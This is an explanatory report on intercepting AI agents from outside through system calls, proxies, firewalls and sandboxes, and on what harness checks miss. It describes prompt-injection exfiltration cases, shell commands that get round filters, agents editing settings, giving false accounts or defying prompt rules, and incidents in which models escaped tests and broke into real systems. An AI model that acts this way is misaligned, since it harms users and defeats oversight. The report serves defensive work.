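# Controlling an unmodified AI agent by intercepting its file, network and screen access

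## What it means to intercept an agent from outside

An AI agent is a language model that an ordinary program runs in a loop. This program, called the harness, sends the model text, carries out the actions the model requests, and returns the results. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are examples of harnesses. Intercepting an agent from outside means placing separate software between the agent and its files, network and screen, so that this software can record, change, delay or block what passes. The agent is "unmodified" in the sense that the model's weights and the harness's source code stay the same, though an operator may change its settings and surroundings, for example by running it in a virtual machine or sending its traffic through a different gateway.

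Someone who wants to know what a conventional program can do to a computer can read its code. An agent's code isn't enough to answer that question, because the model produces much of the agent's behaviour at run time from a request in plain language. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no analysis of the code before it runs can determine what an agent will do. But the agent still opens files and makes connections in the ordinary way, and software outside it can observe both.

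### One turn of the agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's own machine. When the user types a request, the harness assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a note on the current directory and shell, and the user's message, then sends it to a model server over HTTP. The model generates text, which is either a final reply or a structured request known as a tool call. A call to the Codex shell tool contains a command, a working directory and a time limit. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram in the project's README file, and the model generates a request to run `cat README.md`, which prints that file.

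At this point the model has only produced text, and nothing has happened to the user's files. The harness now runs the command, appends the request and the command's output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call. A single turn can include hundreds of calls.

Interception happens between the tool call and its output. To run `cat`, the harness asks the operating system's kernel to start a new process, and that process asks the kernel to open the file. Each such request is a system call. Ordinary programs can normally reach a disk or a network card only through system calls. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for agents, starts from the observation that agents also depend on them for file access, network communication and process management. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, a request to fix a bug in a login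 module may lead to `openat2` calls that open source files, an `execve` call that starts the compiler and another that starts Python to run the tests.

The tool determines which process makes the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a harness's built-in tools, which read, write and search files, from its shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands. With a built-in tool, the harness opens the file. With the shell tool, a child process or one of its descendants opens it. Tools can also come from MCP servers, separate programs that plug into an agent through a common protocol. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox doesn't cover these tools, which have to enforce their own limits. Three different pieces of software on one machine may therefore open the same file on the agent's behalf, and the kernel receives the same kind of request from each.

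Network traffic also begins with a system call, `connect`, which specifies a numeric address and a port. The packets that follow are usually encrypted with TLS, the encryption behind HTTPS. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) points out that, at the system call, installing a package from a registry and sending stolen data to an attacker both look like a connection to some address on port 443. An interceptor that needs the web address or the contents has to read the traffic at a later point, typically at a proxy.

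Agents that use a desktop also act through mouse and keyboard input. OpenAI's *Computer use* documents a loop in which the model receives a screenshot and returns actions such as clicks, typing or scrolling. The harness performs them and sends back a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* works similarly, with 17 tools that include `screenshot`, `left_click` and `type`. The agent's output is an input event, a message that the pointer has moved to certain coordinates and the left button has gone down, or that a key has been pressed. *HIDAgent* (2026) uses two physically separate computers, one of which receives the other's screen images and sends it mouse and keyboard events.

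System calls, packets and input events are levels at which one can observe an agent, and a single action often appears at several of them. A click on a web page may cause the browser to send a request, which it makes through system calls. The agent's communication with its model is also network traffic, at least when the model runs on a provider's servers. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) treats that one connection as internal to the agent. Its monitor decrypts and logs the traffic but always lets it through, since a frontier model can't run without it.

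### Interposition, instrumentation and the four things an interceptor can do

Interposition means placing software, called an interceptor, between a program and a resource it uses, so that the program's requests pass through the interceptor. Instrumentation adds checks or logging inside the agent's own code, libraries or process. For example, a developer might use an agent framework's hooks to log each tool call. Both approaches have drawbacks, and a defender can combine them.

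Some systems don't fit neatly into either category. Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer blocks system calls from outside the tools that make them, but it relies on the harness for much of its context. The harness must report when each tool call starts and ends, pass along the model's stated reason for the call, and append a list of denials to the tool's output. AgentSight, a monitoring system built by Zheng and colleagues, changes no agent code, but it attaches probes to the encryption library in the agent's process to read decrypted messages. Most people would still call both systems interception from outside. A useful way to assess any such system is to ask which of its protections would still work if the harness stopped cooperating.

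An interceptor can observe, alter, delay or refuse.

AgentSight only observes. In one test, Zheng and colleagues had an agent download and build a C project whose README pointed to a web page with a hidden instruction. The agent followed the instruction, read `/etc/passwd` (the system's list of user accounts) and sent the contents to a collection server. AgentSight recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and passed the result to a second language model, which flagged the run as an attack after the agent had already sent the data.

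YoloFS, the filesystem from Zhong and colleagues, changes what a file operation does. It uses a technique called staging: when an agent overwrites a file, YoloFS puts the new version in a holding area and leaves the original alone until the user commits the change. The agent continues as though the write had gone through.

To delay an outgoing request that would change something on a remote server, the monitor in Hempel and colleagues' KAIROS can hold it at a proxy and give the agent a stand-in reply. The agent can then keep working while the monitor decides whether to send the request or discard it. This only works if the agent doesn't need the real answer. When the agent fetches a page, the monitor has to decide before the request goes out.

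Refusal is the simplest of the four to describe, but it has to happen before the action runs. Joos and Pradel gave an agent a tool called `validate_patch` that checked patches but also silently deleted `/etc/gshadow`, a file of group password hashes. AgentBouncer blocked only that deletion, and the agent still finished its task. AgentSentinel, an earlier defence they tested on the same attack, identified the deletion as harmful and killed the process, but it examined events only after they had occurred, so the file was already gone.

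These four verbs overlap. A stand-in reply is both an alteration and part of a delay, and staging could just as well be called a delayed write.

### From the reference monitor to AI agents

The theory behind interception dates from October 1972, when *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported to the US Air Force on computers that people with different security clearances had to share. The usual defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine and clear everyone inside to the highest level. Anderson's panel worried about users with legitimate accounts who could write and run arbitrary programs. An agent with a shell tool fits that description well because it holds valid credentials and can write and run any program.

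The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required the mechanism that implements it to be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough to analyse and test completely, since otherwise there is no basis for believing that it meets the first two requirements. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system, the panel's worked example, met none of the three. Its hardware did not check memory access while most of the supervisor program was running, the supervisor and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, and testers had already broken into it several times.

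Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder named the second requirement complete mediation, as it is still called: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." They meant this to cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. They were also wary of saving time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since.

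*Interposition Agents* (Jones, 1993) made interception practical for programmers who didn't want to reimplement a large part of an operating system's interface each time. (The "agent" in the title is the intercepting code, not an AI.) Its toolkit for a version of Unix let people write interceptors in terms of pathnames, directories and open files instead of raw numbered system calls, and the first design goal was that applications should run unmodified. Jones used the toolkit to build tracing tools and customised views of the filesystem, and proposed further uses. One was a wrapper that would run an untrusted program, watch and limit its actions or merely emulate them, and perhaps ask a person to decide during the run. Another was a command that would run any program, record all its changes to files, and let the user "commit" or "abort" them at the end, which is very close to what YoloFS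 does.

Jones's interceptors ran in the same address space as the program they monitored, which is fine for tracing but presumably lets a hostile program overwrite its monitor. A later design by Jain, in *User Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition*, used one process to intercept another's system calls, with the stated aims of intrusion detection and confinement.

The idea returned for AI agents in 2025 and 2026. AgentSight, which appeared in August 2025, only monitored agents. The 2026 systems mostly enforce limits. ClawLess maps an agent's permissions onto individual Linux system calls, while YoloFS, KAIROS and AgentBouncer hold or block particular effects. YoloFS appeared at SOSP, the operating systems conference where Jones had presented the toolkit 33 years earlier.

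An easier alternative is to write the rules into the prompt. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), which treats agents as a kind of operating system, rejects this on Anderson's grounds. The model receives the rules in the same input as the untrusted text they should control, so the untrusted text can override them, however carefully the rules are worded or the model is trained. The paper adds that moving the check outside the model is also insufficient unless the check covers every path.

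### Who may cause harm, and what has to be trusted

The most ordinary source of harm is a mistake by the model. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files and found the model to be a cause in 168 of them. In 130, the model took an action that didn't match what the user wanted. One agent tried to delete a file named "~", failed to escape the character, and deleted the user's home directory. Prompt injection, where the model follows instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page, file or message, was a cause in only 21. These counts cover only what people noticed and chose to post, so they are a poor measure of how often each problem happens. Credential theft is probably underrepresented, since the victim may never find out.

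Other harm comes from code that the agent runs without recognising it as malicious. A tool may do more than its description says, as `validate_patch` did. A script already on the machine may be malicious, or a project's test suite or one of its dependencies may contain an attack that runs as a side effect of normal work. Joos and Pradel tested prompt injection and these three kinds of malicious code with 85 attack goals each, and 99.41% of the 340 attacks succeeded against an agent with no defence. This rate doesn't reflect only the model's judgement, because when a payload is hidden in a tool or a test, the model may have nothing suspicious to detect.

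Against all of these, interception depends on the soundness of both the interceptor and the kernel or other layer that isolates the agent. Published designs differ in how much else must be trusted. Joos and Pradel also assume that the harness works as intended and that the model, though prone to error and manipulation, is not itself malicious. Hempel and colleagues allow the agent to be fully hostile for confinement, which means that nothing leaves unless it passes through the monitor and the monitor releases it. For the harder problem of releasing only the right things, they assume that the agent doesn't deliberately re-encode data to disguise its origin. They exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, and harm caused solely by the text of the agent's reply.

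Trusting the kernel is a concession, because Linux has tens of millions of lines of code and nobody can test it as completely as Anderson wanted. KAIROS reduces the risk by running the agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel, behind a hardware-enforced boundary, and keeping the monitor on the host. It still depends on the isolation layer and the host working correctly.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test. The agent runs the project's build, and a script in one of the dependencies reads the developer's private SSH key, the file that lets its holder log in to the developer's servers, and sends it to an unknown host. The agent then clicks "Publish" in a browser. Zhong and colleagues describe a similar attack, in which a malicious dependency reads the SSH key and modifies the user's shell configuration during `cargo build`, the standard build command for Rust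 projects. The approval prompt shows the user an innocuous build command.

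## Choosing between interception from outside and checks in the agent's code

If a user asks an agent to make a failing test pass, the agent might run `cargo build`, and the build script might try to read the user's SSH key. A check in the agent's code can require approval before the command runs, but it can't show what the build script will do. A filesystem interceptor would detect the attempt to read the key, but it wouldn't have access to the user's request. The choice between the two approaches therefore depends largely on whether a check needs the request and conversation or the effects of the agent's actions.

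| | Interception from outside | Checks in the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| Information available | Files opened, addresses contacted, input events, and the contents of requests if a proxy decrypts them | The user's request, the tool's name and arguments, the model's stated reason, earlier messages and results |
| What it can stop | Any operation on a channel it covers, whichever program makes it | Tool calls and library calls that a developer has wrapped |
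| Usual way round it | A channel that nobody closed, or a harmful action that looks like ordinary file or network use | A tool that nobody wrapped, or a shell command with an unexpected effect |
| Upkeep | Follows changes in the kernel and in network protocols | Follows changes in tool names, hooks and framework internals |
| Closed-source agent on the user's machine | Works | Works only through hooks and settings that the vendor supplies |
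| Agent on the vendor's servers | Works only at services the customer controls | Works only through controls the vendor supplies |

### How harness checks failed in 290 reports

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of file misuse, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most (205) are GitHub issues. The rest come from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 harnesses. Claude Code has the most reports, with 97, followed by Codex with 61, but these counts may reflect how many people use the products more than how safe they are.

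The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the remaining 290 reports, they classed 158 as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits (demonstrated attacks) and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated impact. To classify the causes, they read 100 reports and defined a set of labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290. The researchers compared its labels with their own on the first 100, reviewed its output by hand and refined the definitions. One report can have several causes. Given this method, a difference of a few cases between two categories probably means little.

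The harness contributed to 218 of the reports, more than the model did, and the user contributed to 105. In 77 reports, shell commands bypassed the rules that the harness applied to its built-in tools. These rules work for the built-in tools because the harness opens the file itself and can check the path against a list. But the agent can get around a rule against reading a file by printing it with `cat`, and a rule against writing by redirecting a command's output into the file.

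Most harnesses match shell commands against patterns. Codex ships 120 such rules in 4,700 lines of code, and Copilot in VS Code ships 122 in 5,600 lines. In 52 reports, a filter failed because it checked the text of a command rather than its effect. To prevent deletion, a filter has to match `rm`, `unlink`, `find -delete`, Python's `os.remove` and many other commands. One command can also have many effects, and attackers have made allowed commands write files or run other code by choosing their arguments.

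However, moving a check outside the agent's code doesn't help much if its rules don't fit the work. In 41 reports, the problem was a sandbox. The sandboxes these harnesses use (Bubblewrap, Landlock and Docker) enforce their limits outside the agent's code, and they blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offered to rerun the failed command without the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts users turned the sandbox off. Even an active sandbox let agents delete project files, because the agents needed write access to the project.

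The study also can't count successes, because users don't file GitHub issues when a filter correctly stops `rm -rf`. The 52 failures therefore can't be used to calculate a failure rate or to estimate how often an outside interceptor would have done better. They do show how these checks fail: in the examples that Zhong and colleagues describe, the agent often got past a check just by using a different command.

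### What the agent's own code knows

A harness has information that no file or network event contains, such as the user's request, the name of each tool and any reason the model gives for calling it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that uses the history of messages and tool results.

Their running example is an agent that has to summarise a vendor's document and email the summary. The document contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an outside address. The agent reads the document, reads a sensitive internal file and calls `send_email`. This email is dangerous because it depends on both the untrusted document and the sensitive file. But sending an email isn't suspicious in itself, and a proxy that reads the message has no record of what prompted it.

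FORGE tracks such dependencies by wrapping functions, which means replacing a function with one that does some extra work and then calls the original. It wraps the functions that agent frameworks such as Langroid, Google's ADK and LangChain use to dispatch tool calls. It also wraps the request methods of two Python libraries, `httpx` and `requests`, to catch tools that contact the web directly. Each wrapper adds an event to a graph and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. For example, a model's response is linked to every message in its prompt.

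Before an action runs, the wrapper pauses it and queries a policy engine, which waits until its copy of the graph includes everything the action may depend on. The policy consists of rules in Datalog, a logic language originally developed for databases. The rule for the email is:

`Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).`

This rule denies any action `a` that sends data outside and depends on both untrusted input and sensitive data. Further rules pass the untrusted and sensitive labels along the graph's links, so if an email depends on a message that depends on the vendor's document, the email also counts as tainted. A denial overrides any rule that would allow the action.

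In a small test with GPT-4.1-mini, the agent leaked the secret file in all five trials when only a prompt forbade it, and in none under three FORGE configurations. On AgentDojo, a larger benchmark of prompt injection attacks, one FORGE policy cut successful attacks on GPT-4o, now an old model, from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent's success on tasks without an attack also fell from 83.7% to 62.5%. A stricter policy, which blocked consequential actions whenever the agent had untrusted content in its context, reduced success on those tasks to 33.2%.

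FORGE did better when the rule was about permission. Palumbo and colleagues tested a medical system whose agents had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a US drug-label database. Over 15 trials, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries without FORGE and none with it, and their answers were correct in every trial with or without it. Enforcing that rule requires knowing whether the particular agent instance has approval, and a system call or packet wouldn't normally carry that information. On a customer-service benchmark, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond.

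In another case study, a FORGE policy blocks the coding agent Copilot Chat from running `git push` until security scans have passed on every recent edit. FORGE uses the graph to confirm that each scan came after the edit it should cover, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by scanning first and editing later. But FORGE detects a push by looking for the text `git push` in the shell command. On the published description, if the agent ran `make release` and that target pushed the code, the push would go through because the command wouldn't contain that text. Filters failed for the same reason in Zhong and colleagues' 52 reports. An interceptor on the connection to the code repository could catch the push whatever command started it, but it would need FORGE's graph to know whether the scans were up to date.

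Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE covers only the functions it wraps. It doesn't intercept code that writes to a raw network socket or communicates directly through standard input and output. Presumably the library wrappers also miss a child process that runs `curl`, since `curl` doesn't use Python's `requests`. FORGE would then be able to check only the original shell command.

### The cost of wrapping every tool

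Checks in the agent's code can also fail without an attacker or an unusual command. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested the approval, cancellation and timeout features of six open-source agent frameworks. Five can pause for approval before an action runs, but in all five the pause stopped only its own branch of the run. An action in a parallel branch went ahead while the person was still deciding, and rejecting the request couldn't undo that action.

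Khan then ran 1,000 randomly generated workflows on one of the frameworks, LangGraph. All 577 actions scheduled in the same step as a pause ran during the pause. With four live models and tasks chosen to provoke the problem, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On an independent customer-service benchmark, the models mostly made changes one at a time, so the fault may seldom matter in ordinary use. But the fault is in the framework's scheduler, and a developer who relies on the approval feature has no reason to suspect it.

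Khan's remedy, SoundGate, moves the decision to a separate process. A wrapper around each tool submits each action to this process and carries it out only after the process releases it. The wrapper is 22 lines long in Python and 42 in JavaScript, and the Python version is essentially the same for every framework. In the test integrations, another 17 to 33 lines connected the wrapper to the framework's own tools or message handlers.

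These figures leave out most of the work of integration, which Khan concedes is finding every tool with side effects in a real codebase. A source scanner can flag direct calls to known tools but misses calls that the code assembles at run time and calls inside third-party packages. If a developer forgets one tool, its actions run as before and nobody gets a warning.

Khan adds interception from outside to catch tools that the developer forgot to wrap. The operator runs the tools in a restricted network environment where the kernel lets them reach only SoundGate. A tool without a wrapper then fails with a "network unreachable" error the first time it tries to contact another server, which alerts the developer to the missing wrapper. The network restriction doesn't cover files or communication between local processes, which need separate restrictions.

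### Testing "strong" against "bypassable"

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about how much a check inside the agent is worth. Wang (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, rates six ways of attaching controls to an agent. Code embedded in the agent's software kit and hooks that run before and after a tool call are "strong". Gateways at an API boundary and local adapters that forward session events are "moderate". Bridges to a vendor's managed platform are "selective", and observers that receive results after the fact are "weak".

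Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentKernel* that "strong" checks are too easy to escape. Their example is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose documentation describes it as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Its policy engine runs in the same process as the agent, so the two share a trust boundary. Such a check can inspect the parameters of a tool call, but a child process that the tool starts can still do things that don't appear in those parameters. Zou and colleagues want a mandatory layer outside the agent that connects permissions to actual system calls.

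Wang's ratings are the author's own judgement and come from work on a commercial control product. A "strong" rating means that the control code can take part at every stage of an action, from the first check to the final record. That is an advantage, but it does not mean the code is hard to bypass. The accompanying tests used 96 traces, made by replaying 24 templates across four types of agent platform. They measured whether the product chose the right response (allow, simulate first, ask for approval or block) and whether its records could be replayed. The product chose correctly every time, but this does not show whether an agent could get around an inline check. Wang's list has no entry for a filesystem or system-call interceptor.

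Zou and colleagues' argument covers two kinds of bypass, the first of which is tampering with the check. In many Python frameworks, a tool is a function in the same process as the wrapper, so a malicious tool could remove the check by restoring the original function. In Claude Code or Codex, shell commands run as child processes and can't ordinarily rewrite the harness's memory, but they may be able to edit its settings on disk. Zhong and colleagues cite three reports of agents changing an editor's security settings.

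The other kind is going around the check, and the evidence for it is much stronger. It includes the 77 shell cases and the `validate_patch` tool that Joos and Pradel used, where the harness recorded a call to a patch checker and the deletion happened inside that tool. For any agent that can run a shell or third-party tools, Zou and colleagues have the stronger argument. For an agent with no shell and a short list of tools written by the operator, an inline check can cover nearly everything, and "strong" is a fair description. The agents with the drug-label database are closer to that case than a coding agent is.

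Zou and colleagues don't claim that system-call checks are enough. A prompt injection inside a tool's response is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. If an agent writes a file based on false information that an attacker planted in its memory, the write looks like any other.

This suggests putting the check outside the agent when a path or destination is enough to define the harm, as with reading an SSH key or contacting an unknown server. Rules about approvals, the order of steps or the origin of data need information from inside the agent. A component inside can supply that information, but the outside component should still be able to refuse an action, and should do so if the information is missing. The operator also has to decide how far to trust information from inside, because a model's stated reason comes from the component being controlled. Among the incidents and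 exploits where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68% and gave a false account of events in 11%.

### Updates, closed-source agents and hosted agents

Rules inside an agent depend on tool names that the vendor can change. Zhong and colleagues list the built-in tools of six harnesses. The tool for reading a file is called `Read` in Claude Code, `read` in OpenCode and `read_file` in Codex. Palumbo and colleagues say that moving their Copilot policy to a different host would require listing all of that host's tools for editing and pushing.

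SoundGate prevents an action from running twice by giving it an identifier, which the framework may be able to supply. But if the framework issues a new identifier when it resumes after a pause, SoundGate no longer detects the repeat, and no error appears. Khan recommends checking for this once for each framework, and checking again after a major update would be sensible.

An outside interceptor needs upkeep too, but at different times. YoloFS, the staging filesystem, is a kernel component that supports Linux 6.8 and 7.0, so it may need changes to work with a new kernel. It is less likely to need changes for a new version of Claude Code, which still opens files through the same system calls.

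The operator can't patch the dispatch function of a closed-source agent on the user's own machine, but can still control the agent's access to files and the network. Vendors often provide hooks as well. Anthropic doesn't publish the default rules of Claude Code's shell filter, but Zhong and colleagues could connect YoloFS to Claude Code through a documented hook that runs before each tool call.

Customers have much less control over agents that run on a vendor's servers. Khan excluded these agents from the tests because they offer no local program to instrument, and a customer can't place a filesystem or a proxy on the vendor's machine. Wang's "selective" and "weak" ratings mostly describe this situation. Wang also distinguishes approvals that can pause an action before it has side effects from approvals that only record what happened, and it is useful to ask a vendor which kind it offers.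 The customer still controls its own end of each connection, so if a hosted agent has to use the customer's database or code repository, the customer can check and refuse requests there.

### Degrees of modification

"Unmodified" is a matter of degree. At one extreme is AgentSight, whose probes require no change to the agent's code.

To read encrypted traffic at a proxy, an operator usually sets an environment variable that sends the agent's web requests to the proxy, and also configures the agent to trust the proxy's certificate. The code stays the same, but the agent now accepts a server identity it would otherwise have rejected. The agent can also ignore the variable.

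Configuration hooks go further, because they insert the operator's command into the agent's loop. YoloFS's setup command registers such a hook with Claude Code, Copilot or Gemini, and the hook passes every shell command to a program called `yolo run`. The setup also installs "skills", written instructions that teach the model to use YoloFS, which changes the model's input but not its weights.

A launch wrapper starts a program inside a restricted environment. `yolo run` does this for each command, giving it a private view of the disk in which YoloFS is the root filesystem. A command inside that view can't reach the real files directly, and the kernel component rejects any attempt from there to change the rules or approve a request. But commands still depend on the hook to enter that view, so if an update to the harness disabled the hook, new commands would run on the ordinary filesystem.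 An operator could avoid this by starting the entire harness inside the wrapper, which changes more of the agent's environment than a hook does but requires less cooperation from the agent.

Source patches are the largest change, but here too the line between a modified and an unmodified agent is unclear. FORGE replaces functions while the program runs, without changing the framework's source files. Khan likewise says, correctly, that SoundGate needs no change to a framework's source, but the operator has to edit the tools. Whether that counts as modifying the agent depends on who wrote the tools.

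AgentBouncer relies on the harness to notify it when each tool call starts and ends. A harness with suitable hooks could presumably be configured to send these notices, while one without hooks would need a source patch. Without the notices, AgentBouncer could still intercept system calls but could no longer match them to the tool calls that caused them.

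## Making every route pass through the interceptor

An interceptor can only check what reaches it. If a proxy records an agent's web traffic but one program on the machine can still connect to the internet directly, data can leave by that route while the proxy's log looks complete. An operator who trusts the log may be worse off than one who knows there is no proxy. To prevent this, the operator has to confine the agent so that the intercepted channel is the only one that works, and then test the confinement.

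### An open connection that nobody had checked

Anthropic's cybersecurity tests show what can happen without that last step. In these tests, a Claude model has to break into a machine on a test network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model's prompts stated that it had no internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, and that neither company knew. After OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its own models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. It later found a fourth incident, from January.

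In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

In its September assessment, Anthropic partly blames the models for disregarding evidence that their targets were real, but also concludes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Monitoring would not have been a full substitute. When Anthropic later ran new monitors over the records, those that read the model's reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI case because they accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation. A firewall rule that compares a destination with a list can't fail in that way.

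OpenAI's models escaped a sealed environment by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability. Checking for open connections might not have prevented that, but it would very likely have prevented Anthropic's incidents.

### Separating the agent from the machine

Confinement starts with the account the agent runs under. An agent that runs as the developer can read whatever the developer can read, and can usually stop or reconfigure an interceptor running under the same account. A separate user account removes both abilities if the file permissions are right, and it lets the firewall identify the agent's traffic by user ID. But the agent still shares one directory tree with everyone else on the machine, so it can access any file that is open to all users.

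Linux namespaces deal with this by giving a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the network interfaces or the list of mounted filesystems. A new mount namespace begins as a copy of the old one, so at first it hides nothing. The launcher then calls `pivot_root`, which makes a chosen filesystem the new root directory and moves the old root to a subdirectory. Once the launcher unmounts that subdirectory, no path leads to the original files. Files that were already open stay usable, so the launcher also has to close any that the agent shouldn't have.

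YoloFS becomes the root filesystem of each command. Zhong and colleagues lay it over the whole disk because agents often touch files outside the project directory. They give Git as an example of partial coverage. Many developers rely on Git to undo an agent's changes, but it tracks only selected files inside a repository and keeps its history in an ordinary directory that the agent can delete.

Containers combine several namespaces, but all containers on a machine share one kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own. *Steerability via constraints* (Winninger, 2026) describes a home-built setup for coding agents that offers both. Winninger considers containers the weaker option because attackers can escape from carelessly configured ones, and even Podman's "rootless" mode has had known vulnerabilities. He uses them only when the agent needs the graphics processor, which is awkward to pass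 through to a virtual machine.

Microsoft reached a similar design after a year of running Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. At first the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote all shared one machine. During a test with no attacker involved, the agent's GitHub token expired. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login and saved the new tokens to disk. Another time, also without an attacker, it had no tool for reading a screenshot, so it uploaded the image to a public text-recognition service, although its prompt prohibited this.

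Microsoft concluded that better checks inside the harness wouldn't have helped, because the agent could have tampered with them. It moved the harness and its policies to a separate trusted system. Each agent's model-written code now runs in its own small virtual machine, which communicates with the harness through a narrow interface. A boundary outside the virtual machine blocks outgoing traffic by default. Credentials also stay outside the virtual machine. A tool such as `git` receives a placeholder, which the proxy at the boundary replaces with a real credential.

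Microsoft could split its harness in two because it owns the source code. An operator with an unmodified agent usually has to put the entire harness inside the boundary, along with its settings files. The operator should then assume that the agent can change those settings, and should keep the interceptor and its rules outside the boundary.

### Leaving the proxy as the only way out

A firewall can enforce the usual proxy setting, which a program could otherwise ignore. In the container version of Winninger's configuration, the agent runs as user 1001 with a read-only system disk, no administrative privileges and a limit of 200 processes. A proxy listens at 10.201.0.1 on port 3128. It accepts only requests to open an encrypted connection on port 443 to a named host on a short list, which includes GitHub, PyPI and a few model providers.

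Three sets of rules in nftables, the Linux packet filter, block everything else:

| Rule set | Active | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_isolate` | Always | Drops traffic from user 1001 to private address ranges, such as the home or office network |
| `agent_uid_egress` | During a container session | Lets user 1001 connect only to the proxy and rejects all other traffic |
| `agent_vm` | During a virtual machine session | Accepts from the virtual machine only address assignment (DHCP), connections to the proxy, and ICMP, the protocol behind `ping` |

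Suppose a build script in the container tries to send an SSH key to an unknown server. If it connects directly, `agent_uid_egress` rejects the connection. If it goes through the proxy, the proxy refuses because the server isn't on the list. If it tries to reach another computer in the office, `agent_isolate` drops the packets. The script's programming language and libraries don't matter, because the kernel applies the rules to every connection that user 1001 opens.

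The rules also conflict with each other. The proxy's address is in one of the private ranges that `agent_isolate` blocks, and in nftables a packet has to pass every chain at a given point, so accepting it in one chain doesn't stop another from dropping it. Winninger points this out and adds an exception for the proxy to the machine's main output chain. By the same logic, `agent_isolate` should also need the exception, ahead of the rule that drops the packet. This is worth testing before copying the setup, though the mistake would at least be safe, since it would leave the agent with no network access.

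A more dangerous failure is possible when a container session starts, because the one permanent rule set blocks only private addresses. Going by the published description, if the start-up script failed to load `agent_uid_egress` and the container started anyway, the agent could reach the whole public internet. It would be safer to make the rule rejecting all traffic from user 1001 permanent and have the script add the exception for the proxy.

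The agent can read the developer's repository through a read-only directory, and it makes its own copy from there. To get the results back, the developer fetches the agent's branches by hand and decides which to merge.

Winninger's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can allow or block GitHub as a whole but can't distinguish one repository from another. Proxies that decrypt traffic can, but they have drawbacks that the section on network traffic discusses. The code is a prototype of about 1,500 lines, and Winninger recommends replacing most of it with OpenShell, a more mature sandbox from NVIDIA. The paper's experiment tested code review, not the firewall.

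Joos and Pradel's AgentBouncer forces traffic through a proxy at the system call, by refusing every `connect` except to the proxy and to the loopback address, which a machine uses to connect to itself. *Grimlock* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) redirects traffic instead. It uses eBPF, which runs small checked programs inside the kernel, to send everything that enters or leaves an agent's virtual machine to a proxy in a second virtual machine. A program that ignores proxy settings should then keep working, whereas under Winninger's rules it fails. *Grimlock* is a three-page design paper and reports no measurements.

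### Checking a system call before it runs

Firewalls and namespaces apply fixed rules. To decide about individual operations while the agent works, an interceptor can use seccomp, a Linux feature that runs a small filter on every system call a process makes. The filter can read the call's number and numeric arguments, but it can't read a file path because it gets only the path's address in the program's memory. So it can block all calls to `open`, but it can't allow `/tmp/notes` and refuse `/etc/shadow`, which stores password hashes.

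The Linux man page *seccomp_unotify(2)* describes seccomp user notification, which fills this gap. The kernel pauses the selected calls and notifies a separate supervisor process, which can read the path from the paused program's memory. The supervisor then returns an error, carries out the operation itself and supplies the result, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call. AgentBouncer uses this mechanism for file, network and process operations, and made an average of 28,167 decisions per task in tasks without an attack.

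Telling the kernel to continue is risky when two threads share memory:

1. One thread calls `open` with the path `/tmp/foo`.
2. The kernel pauses it. The supervisor reads the path and approves the call.
3. Another thread overwrites the path with `/etc/shadow`.
4. The kernel resumes the call, reads the path again and opens `/etc/shadow`.

This is a check-to-use race, in which something changes between the check and the action. *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes it from experience with Janus, a sandbox that passed sensitive system calls to a policy program. Jain and Sekar's earlier user-level design had the same problem and defended against it only partially.

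Even when the text of a path is protected, it can come to refer to a different file. A program can replace a symbolic link (a file that points to another file) just after the check, or rename a directory so that `../../etc/shadow` leads somewhere new. Garfinkel describes several attempts to stop the link attack by forbidding particular operations. Forbidding links to protected files failed because unsafe links might already exist and a program could rename them. When Garfinkel's team forbade renaming links, a program could still rename the directory that contained one. Refusing to open links also failed because the refusal covered only the last part of a path.

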